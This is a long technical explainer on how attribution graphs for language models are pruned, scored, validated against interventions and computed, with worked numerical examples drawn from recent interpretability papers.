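| f2 | 0.17 | 3 | +1 |

Removing f2 stops it from inhibiting f3, so y rises from 2 to 3. Removing f3 lowers y by the same amount, but f3 has three times the influence of f2. The signed shares from the previous section would give these two features equal magnitudes, +50% and −50%. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. This would give f2 no influence, so pruning would remove it first at any threshold.

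### What renormalizing hides

Step 6 divides each row by its sum again, now without the nodes that step 5 removed. In the small graph, f3 used to receive 2/3 of its gross input from f1 and 1/3 from f2. After f2 is removed, f1 supplies all of it.

| Node | Before pruning | Without f2, old shares | Without f2, renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| f3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| e1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
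| e2 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| e1 and e2 together | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

With the shares from before pruning, the inputs account for 83% of the influence on y, so a reader can see that 17% is missing. After renormalization they account for 100%, and e1 appears to be the only cause of the output. The error compounds along a path. If three successive nodes have each lost 40% of their gross input, a path through their remaining inputs carries 0.6³, or 22%, of the influence, but renormalization raises this to 100%.

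Renormalizing also changes the edge ranking. The score of f1→f3 rises from 0.33 to 0.50, which puts it level with the two edges into y. In general, the edges that benefit are those into nodes that have lost most of their inputs, and those are the nodes that the pruned graph explains worst. (In this case the 98% threshold keeps all four remaining edges, so the new ranking makes no difference.)

Readers can tell from the original edge attributions that pruning removed something. In the pruned graph, f3 has an activation of 1, but its only remaining input contributes 2, so something contributing −1 must be missing. A program should therefore use the normalized matrix only to decide what to keep, and display the original attributions. Taken literally, the pseudocode returns the normalized matrix with the weak edges deleted, which also loses the signs. The paper's graphs contain negative edges,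 though, so the team's program presumably keeps the original values.

Token e2 no longer has any outgoing edges. When Liu and colleagues prune graphs for SCAN, they delete such nodes.

### Replacement and completeness

To find out how much pruning removes, one can keep the original shares and treat every deleted node as an error node, as Ameisen and colleagues do. A random walk that reaches an error node ends there. Two scores then measure how much of the graph is explained:

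- The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the logits that comes from token embeddings. In random-walk terms, it is the probability that a walk gets back to a token without hitting an error node.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over all features and logits with their influence as the weight. It is the probability that a single step of a walk avoids an error node.

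For the small graph, they are:

| Features kept | Replacement | Completeness | Average steps per walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, f2 and f3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| f1 and f3 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.33 |
| f1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

In the second row, completeness loses only a third of f3's input. The output and f1 are still fully explained, and their combined weight is more than three times that of f3. Replacement is the stricter measure because it counts every walk that fails to reach a token as a total loss.

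A simple formula connects the scores. A walk ends at the first error node it reaches, so it can hit at most one. With n as the average number of steps, the share of steps that hit an error is therefore the share of walks that end at one, divided by n:

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / n

For the second row, 0.17 / 2.33 = 0.07, which matches the completeness of 0.93.

This helps to interpret the comparison between the two kinds of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one of their test prompts, for transcoders with 10 million features:

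| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so a single step is about as likely to hit an error in either graph. But by the formula, walks average about 2.9 steps in the per-layer graph and about 2.0 in the cross-layer graph. The per-layer graph has a lower replacement score mainly because its longer paths have more chances to hit an error. Averaged over a larger set of prompts, changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

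The average path length from tokens to logits also differs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it is 3.7 in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph. The per-layer graph has one path through seven features that all represent Copenhagen, and the cross-layer transcoder merges these into features in layer 1.

A higher replacement score therefore does not necessarily mean a more faithful graph. If the model strengthens the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the shorter path omits steps that the model carries out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the scores as a guide for development rather than as quantities to optimize.

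The scores also depend on how finely a transcoder divides its output. Suppose a target receives +1 from an error node and +1 from a feature, so half of its input is unexplained. If another transcoder replaces the feature with two features that contribute +3 and −2, the error's share drops to 1/6. Both scores can only go up, even though the features still contribute a total of +1 and the error node still contributes +1. An error node represents everything missing at one layer and position, so opposing contributions inside it cancel before the absolute value is taken, while opposing features each count in full. Comparisons of different-sized transcoders by these scores may therefore favour those whose features cancel more.

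### What the 80% refers to

A pruned graph that keeps 80% of the total influence can keep less than 80% of the explanation, because the total in step 5 counts a random walk once for every node it visits. If deleted nodes receive 20% of the visits and each visit is an independent draw, a walk that visits five features has only a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of avoiding every deleted node.

The relation between the threshold and completeness can be seen from one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group":

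| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 80% to 70% removes 28 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The loss per node rises steadily, and the figures give no clear reason to stop at 80%. Across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that they could usually remove nine tenths of the nodes with a 20% loss of completeness.

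### Thresholds in later work

Most later users have kept the 80% node threshold, and their edge thresholds are either 98% or 95%:

| Work | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 80% | 98% |
| Hanna and colleagues, example code | 80% | 95% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 80% | 98% |

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds of 80% and 95%, the same as the library's example code. It lowers the threshold to 50% for a figure comparing the circuits for one sentence in French, English and German. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating models, keeps the 98% edge threshold but applies it separately to edges from image nodes and edges from text nodes.

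The reason most of these authors give is legibility. Hanna and Ameisen prune for visualization, and Hanna and colleagues because an unpruned graph is too dense to understand. None of them reports a test in which 80% did better than another value. (Memory is a separate constraint, which Hanna and Ameisen handle earlier by computing incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features.)

A program can analyze a larger graph than a person can. Manual analysis of a graph can take an experienced researcher around two hours. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) presents an automatic way to sort features into labelled groups according to how they respond to a handful of related prompts. The paper's graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" still had 1,182 features after pruning.

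*CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph with many pairs of thresholds instead of one, and scores each edge by the fraction of the resulting graphs that contain it. Suppose we prune the small graph with node thresholds of 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, keeping the smallest set that reaches each one. Feature f1 survives all five, f3 survives four and f2 survives two, so the edge f2→f3 scores 0.4. An edge with a high score doesn't depend on an arbitrary cutoff. But raising the node threshold only adds nodes, so a node's survival rate follows its influence rank. If the influence score of a feature such as f2 is too low, averaging over thresholds cannot correct it.

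### Scoring a hand-picked subgraph

Researchers usually select a few features from the pruned graph and group them. They can compute the same two scores for the selection by treating everything outside it as error. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, displays both scores for any subgraph a user builds.

For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic groups with a subgraph that people had annotated on Neuronpedia:

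| Subgraph | Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

They then tested whether the features control the answer. Starting from prompts about the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model changed its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. Both versions used automatic groups for suppression, so only the amplified features differed. The human subgraph did almost as well even though its replacement score was little more than half as high. A low score means that much of the influence on the output goes through other nodes, but the few features in the subgraph may still determine which capital the model names.

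Influence alone did not identify those features well. When Birardi and Paulo selected features by influence and ignored the groups, at most 6 of the 49 answers changed, even with about 100 features per attempt. Many influential features probably play a role in every such prompt, such as recognizing that a place name should come next, so amplifying them doesn't favour one capital over another.

Hanna and Ameisen use path sums to measure the proportion of influence between tokens and logits that passes through a chosen group of nodes, without pruning the rest of the graph. In the small graph, half of the influence passes through f3 and a sixth through f2. Their groups consist of features for a word that the model has yet to write, such as "accountant" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". The model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes that word. In Qwen-3 models,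 the proportion tended to be higher when the model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to. For "a", the more common article, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The proportions were low in both cases, which they attribute to features that promote "a" and "an" equally.

### Influence on something other than the next token

A feature's influence is relative to the node where the walks begin. If they begin at a logit, pruning discards features that matter to the model's internal state but have little effect on the next word.

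*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal vectors. The paper builds one graph for the probe's score and one for the next-token logit on the same prompts, then removes the features unique to each graph in turn. For toxicity in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, removing the features found only in the probe graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing the features found only in the logit graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8.

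The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma 2, removing the probe-only features changed the predicted token on a quarter of the prompts, and in Llama 3.2 it left the probe's score almost unchanged. For toxicity, though, a graph pruned by influence on the next token would have left out much of what the model used to recognize it.

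## What must be linear, and what happens when it is not

The path sum from a feature to the output is a derivative taken with four things fixed at their values on the prompt: the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, the transcoders' errors and the set of active features. Ameisen and colleagues use the name "local replacement model" for the network with the first three fixed. On the original prompt, it reproduces every activation and logit of the real model, and each feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges plus a constant. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), an early paper on such graphs, stresses that for a given input they do not linearly approximate any nonlinear function.

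One can check this numerically by adding up the edges into a node and comparing the sum with the node's preactivation. In the image-generating models studied in *DifFRACT*, the sum of the unpruned edges differed from the target's preactivation by 8% on average for image features and 5% for text features. Most of the gap arose because the program drops edges below a fixed size.

The decomposition is exact for the values on one prompt. It may not exactly predict what happens when someone changes a node, because the four fixed quantities can change too. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away.

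### Attention patterns

Freezing the attention patterns lets one trace a feature's effect across token positions, but it leaves out any effects the feature has by changing where a head attends.

Suppose a head at the last token attends to two earlier positions with scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The values at these positions are 10 and 0, so the head outputs 8.8. Suppose also that the score of 2 comes entirely from a feature k at the first position, and that k contributes nothing to the values. Then k has no path to the output through this head, and the path sum predicts that removing k changes nothing. In the real head, removing k makes both scores 0 and both weights 0.5, so the output drops to 5.

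An ordinary gradient captures part of this effect because it lets the attention pattern change. The output changes by 10 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 1.05 per unit of score, so the gradient predicts a drop of 2.1 when the score falls by 2. The actual drop is 3.8, because the softmax is nonlinear.

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission makes the graph essentially useless. In one, the text mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model picked out that token, which was probably because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this mechanism in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result a kind of regression.

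The same happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the options, but does not show why the model chose B over A or C.

### Normalization denominators

Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size. Freezing that divisor makes the step linear. (Layer normalization also subtracts the vector's mean, which is linear already.)

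Suppose a model divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and a target feature reads only the first entry. The target then receives 3/5 = 0.6. If an earlier feature wrote the 4, its virtual weight to the target is zero, because the target does not read the second entry. But removing the earlier feature reduces the length to 3, so the target receives 1.0.

A frozen divisor also passes on changes in magnitude that real normalization would remove. If the whole vector doubles, the output of a real normalization stays the same, but the output of the frozen version doubles. This could matter in practice because the length of the residual vector grows from layer to layer in many models, including the 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues. They cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that models use this growth to avoid having to erase old information, by writing new information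 at a larger scale and letting the divisor shrink the old. A frozen graph contains the resulting scale but doesn't attribute it to any feature.

### Transcoders and constant errors

When transcoders replace the MLPs, the only nonlinearity left there is one threshold per feature. Error nodes make the values match the original model's on the prompt, but they are constants, so they do not change when something upstream does.

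Suppose that in the small graph with two inputs and three features, a neuron that the transcoder does not capture also takes f1 as input and adds 0.5 to y. This 0.5 appears in the graph as an error node with no incoming edges, so the path sum from f1 leaves it out, even though removing f1 would remove it.

In *DifFRACT*, error nodes supplied about 30% of the input to image features but 3.5% of the input to text features. They can also dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, that the model refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens is an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

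A small error would not show that the transcoder computes its output the same way the MLP does. If two signals always occur together in the training data, a transcoder feature can read one of them while the MLP reads the other. The outputs then agree on ordinary text but differ when an experimenter changes only one of the signals.

Without the constants, errors at one layer feed into the next and compound. In a test of this uncorrected version, with attention patterns free to change, the 18-layer model with all its MLPs replaced chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. That result shows how well the transcoder substitutes for the MLPs, but it is less informative about path sums because attribution graphs use the corrected model.

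### The set of active features

The remaining nonlinearity is inside the graph, between a feature's preactivation and its activation. An edge into a feature is exact because it describes the preactivation. A path that continues through the feature is exact only if the activation also changes linearly with the preactivation, which holds only while the feature stays on.

In the small graph, removing f2 raises y from 2 to 3. This matches f2's path sum of −1 because f3 stays on and passes the change along.

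Feature f1 has an activation of 2 and a path sum of 1.5, so removing it should lower y by 3, from 2 to −1. But f3's preactivation falls from 1 to −1, so f3 switches off and y falls only to 0. The path from f1 through f3 contributes 2 to y, and inhibition from f2 cancels 1 of that, so switching f3 off lowers y by only 1.

The prediction fails at a definite point, as one can see by scaling f1 instead of removing it:

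| f1 multiplied by | Preactivation of f3 | Predicted y | Actual y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

The path sum is exact until f1 loses half its activation and wrong beyond that point, but it can become correct again if something else also changes. For example, removing both f1 and f2 leaves f3's preactivation at exactly 0, and y is 0, which matches the sum of the two predictions.

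The inverse matrix can be used to check the linear prediction with little computation. Its column for f1 holds the path sums from f1 to all other nodes, which give the predicted change in every preactivation. Removing f1 should lower f3 by 2, but f3 is only 1, so it must switch off, and any prediction downstream of f3 is unreliable. Recomputing the features layer by layer with the thresholds applied corrects this.

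Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU features, which output zero until the preactivation exceeds a positive threshold and then output the preactivation unchanged. The path sum therefore fails suddenly when a feature crosses its threshold. If f3 had a threshold of 0.8, cutting f1 by 15% would lower f3's preactivation to 0.7 and switch f3 off. The output would be 0.85, while the path sum predicts 1.55.

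Features can also switch on. Suppose a feature f4 receives +1 from e2 and −2 from f1, and writes to y with weight 1. Its preactivation is −1, so it is inactive and the graph does not contain it. Removing f1 turns it on, and y ends at 1 instead of 0. The check with the inverse would not detect this because f4 has no row in the matrix.

Ameisen and colleagues found a case like this in how models handle names. Features that represent being unable to answer are on by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore has to include the suppressed features, even though they are inactive on that prompt. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including every feature that was active on either prompt. This requires guessing which comparison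 is relevant. They suggest also searching for inactive features that a single ablation would turn on.

### Why experiments confirm direct effects almost automatically

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the real model and measure the effects, using a method they call constrained patching. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so they first choose a range of layers. They take the MLP outputs from the original run, alter the feature's contribution to each output in the range, and clamp the outputs to the altered values. After the range, the MLPs compute normally. The attention patterns stay at their original values, so these experiments cannot detect the attention effects that the graph leaves out.

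The choice of range determines which effects the experiment can measure. Suppose f1 is in layer 1 and f3 is in layer 2. If the range covers only layer 1, f3 can respond, and removing f1 gives y = 0. If the range also covers layer 2, the clamp holds f3's contribution at 1, so removing f1 removes only its direct edge to y, and y = 1.

In both cases f3's preactivation falls by 2, exactly the attribution of the edge f1→f3. The graph computes that edge from f1's decoder vector, the frozen attention and f3's encoder vector. The experiment uses the same three components when it subtracts the decoder vector and measures the change at f3. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are almost forced to confirm direct effects, and are guaranteed to do so if the range ends at the target's own layer. A dictionary of random vectors would also pass this part of the test.

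The evidence therefore comes from knock-on effects, in which changing one feature alters a second, which alters a third. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one group of features for the last digits and another for the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the whole last-digit pathway weakened and the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 should likewise have produced the last digit of 6 + 6, which is 2, but the model answered 91.

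Several choices in these case studies make success more likely. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effects, and reported the layer range with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they multiplied activations by −1 or a more negative number, which gives negative values that no ReLU feature can have. In a prompt where the model writes an acronym, a feature that promotes A as the second letter had a clear effect only when its activation was multiplied by −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

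### Influence scores against measured effects

In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph, using constrained patching over different ranges of layers. They used KL divergence to measure how much each ablation changed the model's next-token predictions. They then compared three predictors of this effect: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its indirect influence over all paths. Indirect influence correlated best with the effect, followed by direct edges and then activation.

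This is the clearest support for counting indirect paths, because leaving them out leaves only the direct edge. The correlations use the logarithms of both quantities, so they are higher when the order of magnitude is right. KL divergence is never negative, so the test does not show whether the graph can distinguish a feature that supports the prediction from one that opposes it.

A second experiment on 20 prompts examined pairs of features. The researchers ablated each source feature over three layers, starting with its own, and measured the relative change in the activation of every downstream feature. The absolute value of this change had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the source's influence on the downstream feature. Few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect.

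The clamp blocks every path through an intermediate feature within the three layers. For targets in that range, the experiment measures only the direct effect, which it is almost certain to confirm, so the 0.72 does not isolate how well the graph predicts indirect effects.

Thresholds also distort the comparison. In the small graph, f1 has an influence of 2/3 on f3 and f2 has 1/3. Removing f1 lowers f3's activation from 1 to 0, and removing f2 raises it from 1 to 2, so both change it by 100%. An activation cannot fall by more than its full value, which limits the measured effect of removing a strong supporter but does not limit its influence score.

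The third experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the real model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both at a single token position by changing an upstream feature, adding a feature's encoder vector or adding a random direction. They froze attention patterns in both models but let inactive features become active. At every later layer, they compared the resulting changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

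One layer later, the similarity was around 60–80%, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, rescaling cannot bring the error below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, measured relative to the real change. So at the top of the similarity range, most of the error is in the direction of the change and little is in its size.

In later layers, the direction drifts gradually, while the size of the change can become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization is the cause, since real normalization would limit a change that grows from layer to layer. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar cosines, though errors in the largest ones built up slightly faster after several layers.

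A long path is therefore weaker evidence about the real model than a short one with the same weight. As Ameisen and colleagues note, the decay is hard to reconcile with the successful case studies. The coarse checks in those studies may partly explain the discrepancy, because a direction that is only roughly right can still push the model's answer the predicted way.

### Tests in the unfrozen model

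*DifFRACT* reports a stricter version of the test on pairs of features. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 features with the most total influence on the others. They subtracted one feature's contribution from the MLP output at one position in the original image model, ran the rest of the model normally, and measured the change in the preactivations of the other 29. Attention and normalization could change in response, and no clamp blocked indirect effects.

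| Targets | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, FLUX.1[schnell] | 51 | 0.68 |
| Text features, FLUX.1[schnell] | 35 | 0.55 |
| Image features, FLUX.1[dev] | 80 | 0.62 |
| Image features, SD3.5-medium | 80 | 0.58 |

The path sum keeps much of its predictive power when nothing stays frozen, at least in these models. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 across the graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], and pairs with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effect. The strongest connections were easier to predict than the middling ones, which is useful in a tool for finding the main paths. But the test discards the sign, and it uses only features that the graph already ranks highly, so it cannot reveal important features that the graph misses.

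*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares ways of predicting the effect of removing a single dictionary feature in four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly far more often than probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. A gradient is a path sum over the real model's derivatives, so the result supports first-order methods in general but does not test the frozen version that attribution graphs use.

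Ablation is itself an imperfect measure of influence, because removing a component that contributed to the original prediction can have little effect if the rest of the model compensates. In the GPT-2-sized model that Oskin studied, eight components at a position were enough to produce the predicted token after he zeroed all other MLP neurons and attention channels there, but he had to remove thirteen components to change the prediction.

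### Bringing attention patterns into the graph

A head's attention score is the dot product of a query vector at the attending position and a key vector at a position it may attend to. Each vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its position, so if the residual stream at both positions is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call these terms QK attributions and list them by size.

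Such pairs do not fit into an adjacency matrix. Suppose the score of 2 in the earlier example comes from a query feature with activation 1, a key feature with activation 2 and a weight of 1 between them. Removing either feature, or both, lowers the score by 2. A sum over paths would add the two effects and predict a drop of 4 for removing both. Kamath and colleagues therefore keep the pairs as an annotation to the graph.

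They also have to know which heads carry each edge. This is hard to determine for an edge between two transcoder features, because the matrix product gives the total over all chains of heads without separating them, and there are too many chains to list. One can compute how much passes through a given head by multiplying the sum over paths into it by the sum over paths out of it, but a chain of two heads then counts towards both.

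Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that an edge can use several heads of one layer side by side but never a chain of heads from different layers. They train sparse autoencoders, dictionaries that reconstruct a vector from itself, on the residual stream after each layer. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, head h's share of the edge, its head loading, is

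a(s) · a(t) · (v_t · OV_h · v_s) · α_h

where v_s and v_t are the features' decoder vectors and α_h is the head's attention weight between their positions. The loss is that the transcoders are gone, so edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may describe only a narrow neighbourhood of the prompt. The alternatives that keep transcoders accumulated more reconstruction error, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

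For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads respond to query-key pairs in which the key side carries features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed those features only where the selected heads compute their keys, without changing the information those heads move. The model then stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so other heads evidently compensate when the usual ones stop attending.

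In their fact-checking example, summing over heads had hidden which heads carry the influence. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that decide the answer receive strong input from similar features on the word "banana", but through different heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour is right, and another set does when it is wrong. Suppressing "yellow" and adding "red" on the query side switched attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer to no.

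The method explains attention scores, but the softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to one token because another had a low score. Kamath and colleagues can see the negative terms behind such low scores but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. Error nodes also remain a problem. In the question about the war, they traced the choice of B to features that mark the correct option, but could not work out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

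Other approaches change the attention layers. An update from Anthropic's interpretability researchers on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which replace an attention layer with sparse features that each have their own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that most attention weights are zero. On ten pruned graphs, the sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original to account for 90% of the attribution between features. That leaves much less to explain, though the attribution still takes the attention patterns as given. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals in a token's vector that cause a head to attend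 to it.

Chen and colleagues include attention scores in the paths. Their method splits the credit that reaches a head equally among the values, keys and queries. The equal split is a convention, since the head's output depends on all three together. The totals are no longer derivatives.

They tested the paths on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. Earlier researchers had established the circuit for this task by intervening on single connections. In that circuit, the heads that suppress the repeated name act on the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. When tracing back from the copying heads, the method found the suppressing heads among the query inputs every time, with a median rank of 1, but among the key inputs only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. A graph with frozen attention patterns has no query inputs, so it could not contain this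 connection.

The strength of single connections also predicted the effects of interventions. Chen and colleagues removed a component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within layers, the rank correlation between their connection scores and the increase in prediction error was between 0.72 and 0.96 for models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The scores measure direct connections, without summing over paths.

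For whole paths, high credit did not guarantee a causal role. First-layer components received high credit on every prompt, including controls without a repeated name. On the controls, the known circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the important inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. Comparing a prompt with a matched control separated the two groups, which the path totals for a single prompt could not do.

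## Computational cost with thousands of active features

Computing path sums for a real prompt requires training the transcoders, finding the edges between all the features active on the prompt, and adding up the paths. The last step takes by far the least compute, even though there are so many paths.

### Training the transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues roughly estimate how many GPU hours it takes to train cross-layer transcoders on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. They assume an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, running at half its peak speed.

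| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10^20 | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10^21 | 3,844 |

The second run takes 18 times as much computation as the first. The additional features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the second model, which has longer vectors and 42 layers instead of 26.

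A cross-layer feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. According to *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method on a toy model, a cross-layer transcoder for L layers has (L + 1)/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. That is 9 times as many for 17 layers and 32.5 times as many for 64. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer ones or better with the same training compute, because they need far fewer features to reach a given quality. The researchers' training code computes all the inactive features, and they estimate that skipping these could cut the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers.

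Transcoders are trained once per model, and many researchers can then use them. Hanna and colleagues list published transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For models without transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that raw MLP neurons, which need no training, would still give useful graphs.

### One backward pass per feature

The edges depend on the prompt, so the program must recompute them for each prompt, with one backward pass per target. Ameisen and colleagues note that compute time is linear in the number of active features and that the model's own backward pass accounts for most of it. With about a hundred active features per token, a prompt of 100 tokens has 10,000 targets and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 100,000. Each pass also takes longer on a longer prompt, so the total time grows at least quadratically with prompt length.

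Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters. A forward pass needs around two operations per parameter and token, or about 5 × 10^11 for 100 tokens. If a backward pass took as many, 10,000 of them would take about 5 × 10^15 operations. The true figure is lower because the gradient does not pass through the MLPs.

Evidence about the method is limited because generating graphs takes so much computation. Ameisen and colleagues give this as their reason for evaluating their graphs on only 260 prompts.

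Earlier work on feature circuits set each active feature to zero in turn and reran the model. Hanna and colleagues point out that this takes one forward pass per feature, which requires a lot of compute even for small models. Each run also measures only one feature's total effect on the output, while a backward pass gives all the edges into a feature.

The computation needs so many passes because it uses absolute values. The signed sum over all paths from a feature to a logit is a derivative, so one backward pass through the local replacement model, with the gradient flowing through the active features, gives this sum for every feature. But a backward pass keeps only running totals, and unsigned influence requires taking the absolute value of each edge before adding. The program therefore has to compute the edges one target at a time.

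One could shortlist features by their signed sums and compute edges only for those. This would leave out any feature whose positive and negative paths cancel, such as the neuron for the digit 3 in the networks of Liu, Ganguli and colleagues.

### Adding up the paths

The table compares ways of computing the influence scores once the program has found all the edges and stored them as a dense matrix of 32-bit numbers. The last row repeats the upper estimate for computing the edges of Gemma 2 2B.

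| | 10,000 nodes | 100,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the matrix | 0.4 GB | 40 GB |
| General inverse | 2 × 10^12 operations | 2 × 10^15 |
| Inverse that uses the triangular structure | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 27 vector–matrix products | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^11 |
| One back substitution | 10^8 | 10^10 |
| Computing the edges | up to 5 × 10^15 | up to 5 × 10^17 |

An H100 at half its peak speed for 32-bit numbers performs about 3 × 10^13 operations per second. Inverting a general matrix therefore takes less than a tenth of a second for 10,000 nodes and about a minute for 100,000. Memory is the tighter limit, because the matrix and its inverse together take up 80 GB for 100,000 nodes, which is all the memory an H100 has.

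Pruning doesn't need the full inverse that the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues computes, because it uses only one row of numbers, the influence of each node on the logits. Multiplying the logit weights by A, then multiplying the result by A again, and so on, gives the same row if one adds up all the intermediate results. For the small graph with two inputs, three features and one output, this takes three steps:

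| Step | e1 | e2 | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Each row shows where a random walk from y is after that many steps. The fourth step gives only zeros because every walk has ended by then. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so 27 steps are enough.

Including several logits takes no extra work, since their probabilities all go into the same starting vector. Computing the edge scores requires only the finished row and the matrix A. The full inverse is useful for questions about many pairs of nodes, such as how strongly each feature influences every later feature.

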